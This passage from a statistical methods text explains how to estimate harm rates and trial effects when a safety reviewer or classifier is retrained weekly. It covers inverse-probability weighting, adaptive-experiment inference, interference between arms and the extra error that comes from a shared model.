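To see how drifting review probabilities can bias an estimate, suppose users send 8,000 unusual requests a week for 10 weeks. The reviewer examines a random 20% of them in the first week, and weekly retraining halves that rate each time. The harm rate is 1% in the first five weeks and 3% in the last five, so the average is 2%. But 97% of the reviews happen in the first five weeks, so an analyst who pools all the reviewed cases would estimate 1.06%.

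Logged probabilities remove this bias, because the analyst can weight each reviewed case by the inverse of that week's review rate. But by the tenth week reviewers see only about three of the 8,000 requests, and each counts as 2,560 requests. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which makes it almost useless for measuring a rate of 2%. A minimum review rate of 1%, which the company has to set in advance, would add about 300 reviews to the original 3,200 and cut the standard error to 0.45 points.

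The influence of earlier verdicts is easier to deal with. Nugent and colleagues allow for something similar in their tuberculosis study, where whether a person had a second test could depend on that person's recorded history. They assume that, among people with the same history, second test results are missing at random. With a retrained reviewer, the relevant history includes the verdicts on everyone else's cases. The analyst doesn't need to model all of that if the log includes each case's review probability. If the company did not log the probabilities but kept every model version and its review rule, it could recalculate them by running the saved versions on the saved requests.

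Even if each version is logged, the trial's result is an average over versions, as it would have been in MASAI if the software had changed partway through. With the log, the analyst can also estimate each version's effect separately, though with less data for each.

Freezing the model gives the company one version to evaluate, and if both arms are frozen, data from one arm can't change the model in the other. But the result applies only to the frozen model. In Si's simulations, freezing had almost as much bias as pooling, because the goal was to estimate the effect of an algorithm that keeps learning. A company that plans to retrain every week should treat the retraining schedule as part of the policy and run the trial long enough for the effects of retraining to appear.

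If the arms share training data, changing the policy in one cluster can alter results in all of them. Most methods can't account for this. According to *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026), existing analyses of trials that randomise both clusters and the units within them have largely assumed that clusters don't affect one another. Keeping each arm's training data separate makes the two arms independent again, though clusters within an arm may still share a model.

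### Estimates from data that a learning system collects

Statisticians call data *adaptively collected* when earlier results influence which data come next. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, show that weighting by known probabilities remains unbiased in this setting. For T cases, with e as a case's review probability at the time, the estimate is

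prevalence = (1 ÷ T) × [sum of 1 ÷ e over all harmful cases that reviewers saw]

The formula works even if past verdicts determined e and the mix of cases changed over time, provided that e was never zero. The analyst can make the estimate more precise by adding a prediction m, which any model can supply as long as it uses only earlier cases and the current case's features. Each unreviewed case then contributes m, and each reviewed one contributes

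m + (true status − m) ÷ e

where the true status is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. The second term corrects the prediction, much as TMLE does.

The usual 95% interval requires more than an unbiased estimate. Li and Zhao show that it is valid for large T if the smallest possible e shrinks more slowly than 1 ÷ √T and if e either settles down or depends only on recent cases. A fixed minimum review rate meets the first condition, but a rate that halves every week does not. They also assume that outcomes are bounded, that the variance doesn't vanish, and that each case's potential outcomes are fixed. A user who rewords a request after an earlier block would violate the last assumption.

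Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain what goes wrong if the probabilities never settle. Suppose a company briefly tries two equally good policies, then gives 90% of the traffic to whichever did better. Luck decides which policy that is. A weighted estimate of the harm under either policy has about three times as much random error if that policy gets 10% of the traffic rather than 90%. Over many repetitions, the estimates would follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, which the usual interval doesn't allow for.

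In this example, the plain average of the cases under each policy still has a valid interval, because the trial period is a tiny share of the data. If the trial period lasts for half the experiment, the plain average fails too. Bibaut and Kallus describe three remedies:

- The analyst can reweight the cases to keep the variance stable, which works when the experiment's length is fixed in advance.
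- An *always-valid* interval holds at every moment, so the company can stop whenever it likes, but it is usually wider.
- The analyst can work out the actual, non-normal distribution of the estimate and build the interval from that.

Shen, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments*, show that ordinary efficient estimators remain valid without correction if the data collection is *directionally stable*, meaning stable in the one respect that matters for the quantity of interest. Weighting by probabilities then makes the estimate less precise than necessary. However, they assume that the mix of cases stays the same, that outcomes depend on features and decisions in the same way throughout, and that this relationship is linear. Those assumptions suit a stable market better than a population of attackers who change tactics, for which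 Li and Zhao's weighting seems safer.

A model that learns from many users at once creates another problem, because one user's results affect how it treats the next. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, proved that standard formulas can then understate the variance, even if the users are otherwise unrelated. Their corrected formula, the *adaptive sandwich estimator*, adds the uncertainty from the learning itself. It requires the learned policy to approach a fixed limit as the number of users grows.

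The policy's probabilities must also change smoothly as the model learns, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the field. A classifier that flags everything above a threshold doesn't meet this requirement, because a slight change in a score can move a request's chance of review from 0 to 1. The survey describes inference after this kind of shared learning as largely an open problem.

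Epidemic testing is harder still, because infections spread between people while the choice of whom to test changes with earlier results. Malenica (2022), in *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance with Network and Temporal Dependence*, points out that so much dependence reduces the data to a single observation. The method uses TMLE, and it draws on patterns across people, over time or both to find the testing strategy that works best. Attacks on a chat assistant may spread similarly if users copy one another.

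### When one model serves every cluster in an arm

Separate training data keep one arm from influencing the other, but every cluster in an arm still depends on the same model. If that model happens to be unusually good or bad, it shifts the results in every cluster in that arm.

Suppose a trial has 10 clusters in each arm, and the share of harm stopped varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The two-stage formula gives

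reported standard error = √(5² ÷ 10 + 5² ÷ 10) = 2.2 points

Now suppose that retraining is partly a matter of luck. If the company repeated the whole process, random starting values and the chance order of early cases would produce a slightly different model, and the arm's average would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. This adds 3² to the variance for each arm:

actual standard error = √(2.2² + 3² + 3²) = 4.8 points

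The formula can't capture the extra error, because a shared error moves all the clusters in an arm together. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true effect only about 66% of the time. If the two policies were identical, the trial would show a significant difference about one time in three.

Adding clusters makes the interval narrower but leaves the shared error in place:

| Clusters per arm | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | Intervals containing the true effect |
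|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 8% |

Si's A/A tests suggest that this problem can be severe. They randomised individual users, but all the users in an arm shared a model, and separately trained models with identical settings usually produced a significant difference. Pooling avoided these false positives because both arms shared one model, so chance variation in its training cancelled out of the comparison, but pooling also brought back symbiosis bias.

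Adding clusters would shrink the shared error if the error came only from a shortage of training data and the new clusters supplied more. Zhang and colleagues' correction covers a similar case, in which the model approaches a fixed limit as users are added. More clusters would not help if chance events early in training had a lasting effect on the model, such as causing it never to examine software requests.

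Whether the 3 points count as error depends on the company's decision. If it is choosing between the two trained models and will freeze the winner, each model's luck is part of what it would deploy, so the smaller standard error is appropriate. If it is choosing a retraining method for the next few years, the new models will have new luck, so the larger standard error is appropriate.

To measure that luck, the company needs several independently trained models in each arm. If each of the 10 clusters had its own model, with the same standard deviation of 3 points, the luck would average out across clusters. The actual standard error would be 2.6, and the usual formula would estimate it correctly because the models' luck would show up as differences between clusters. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the arm's data, so it might perform worse than the single model the company means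 to deploy. Training 10 models on the arm's full data with different random starting values would avoid this problem, but they would all share whatever was unusual about that data.
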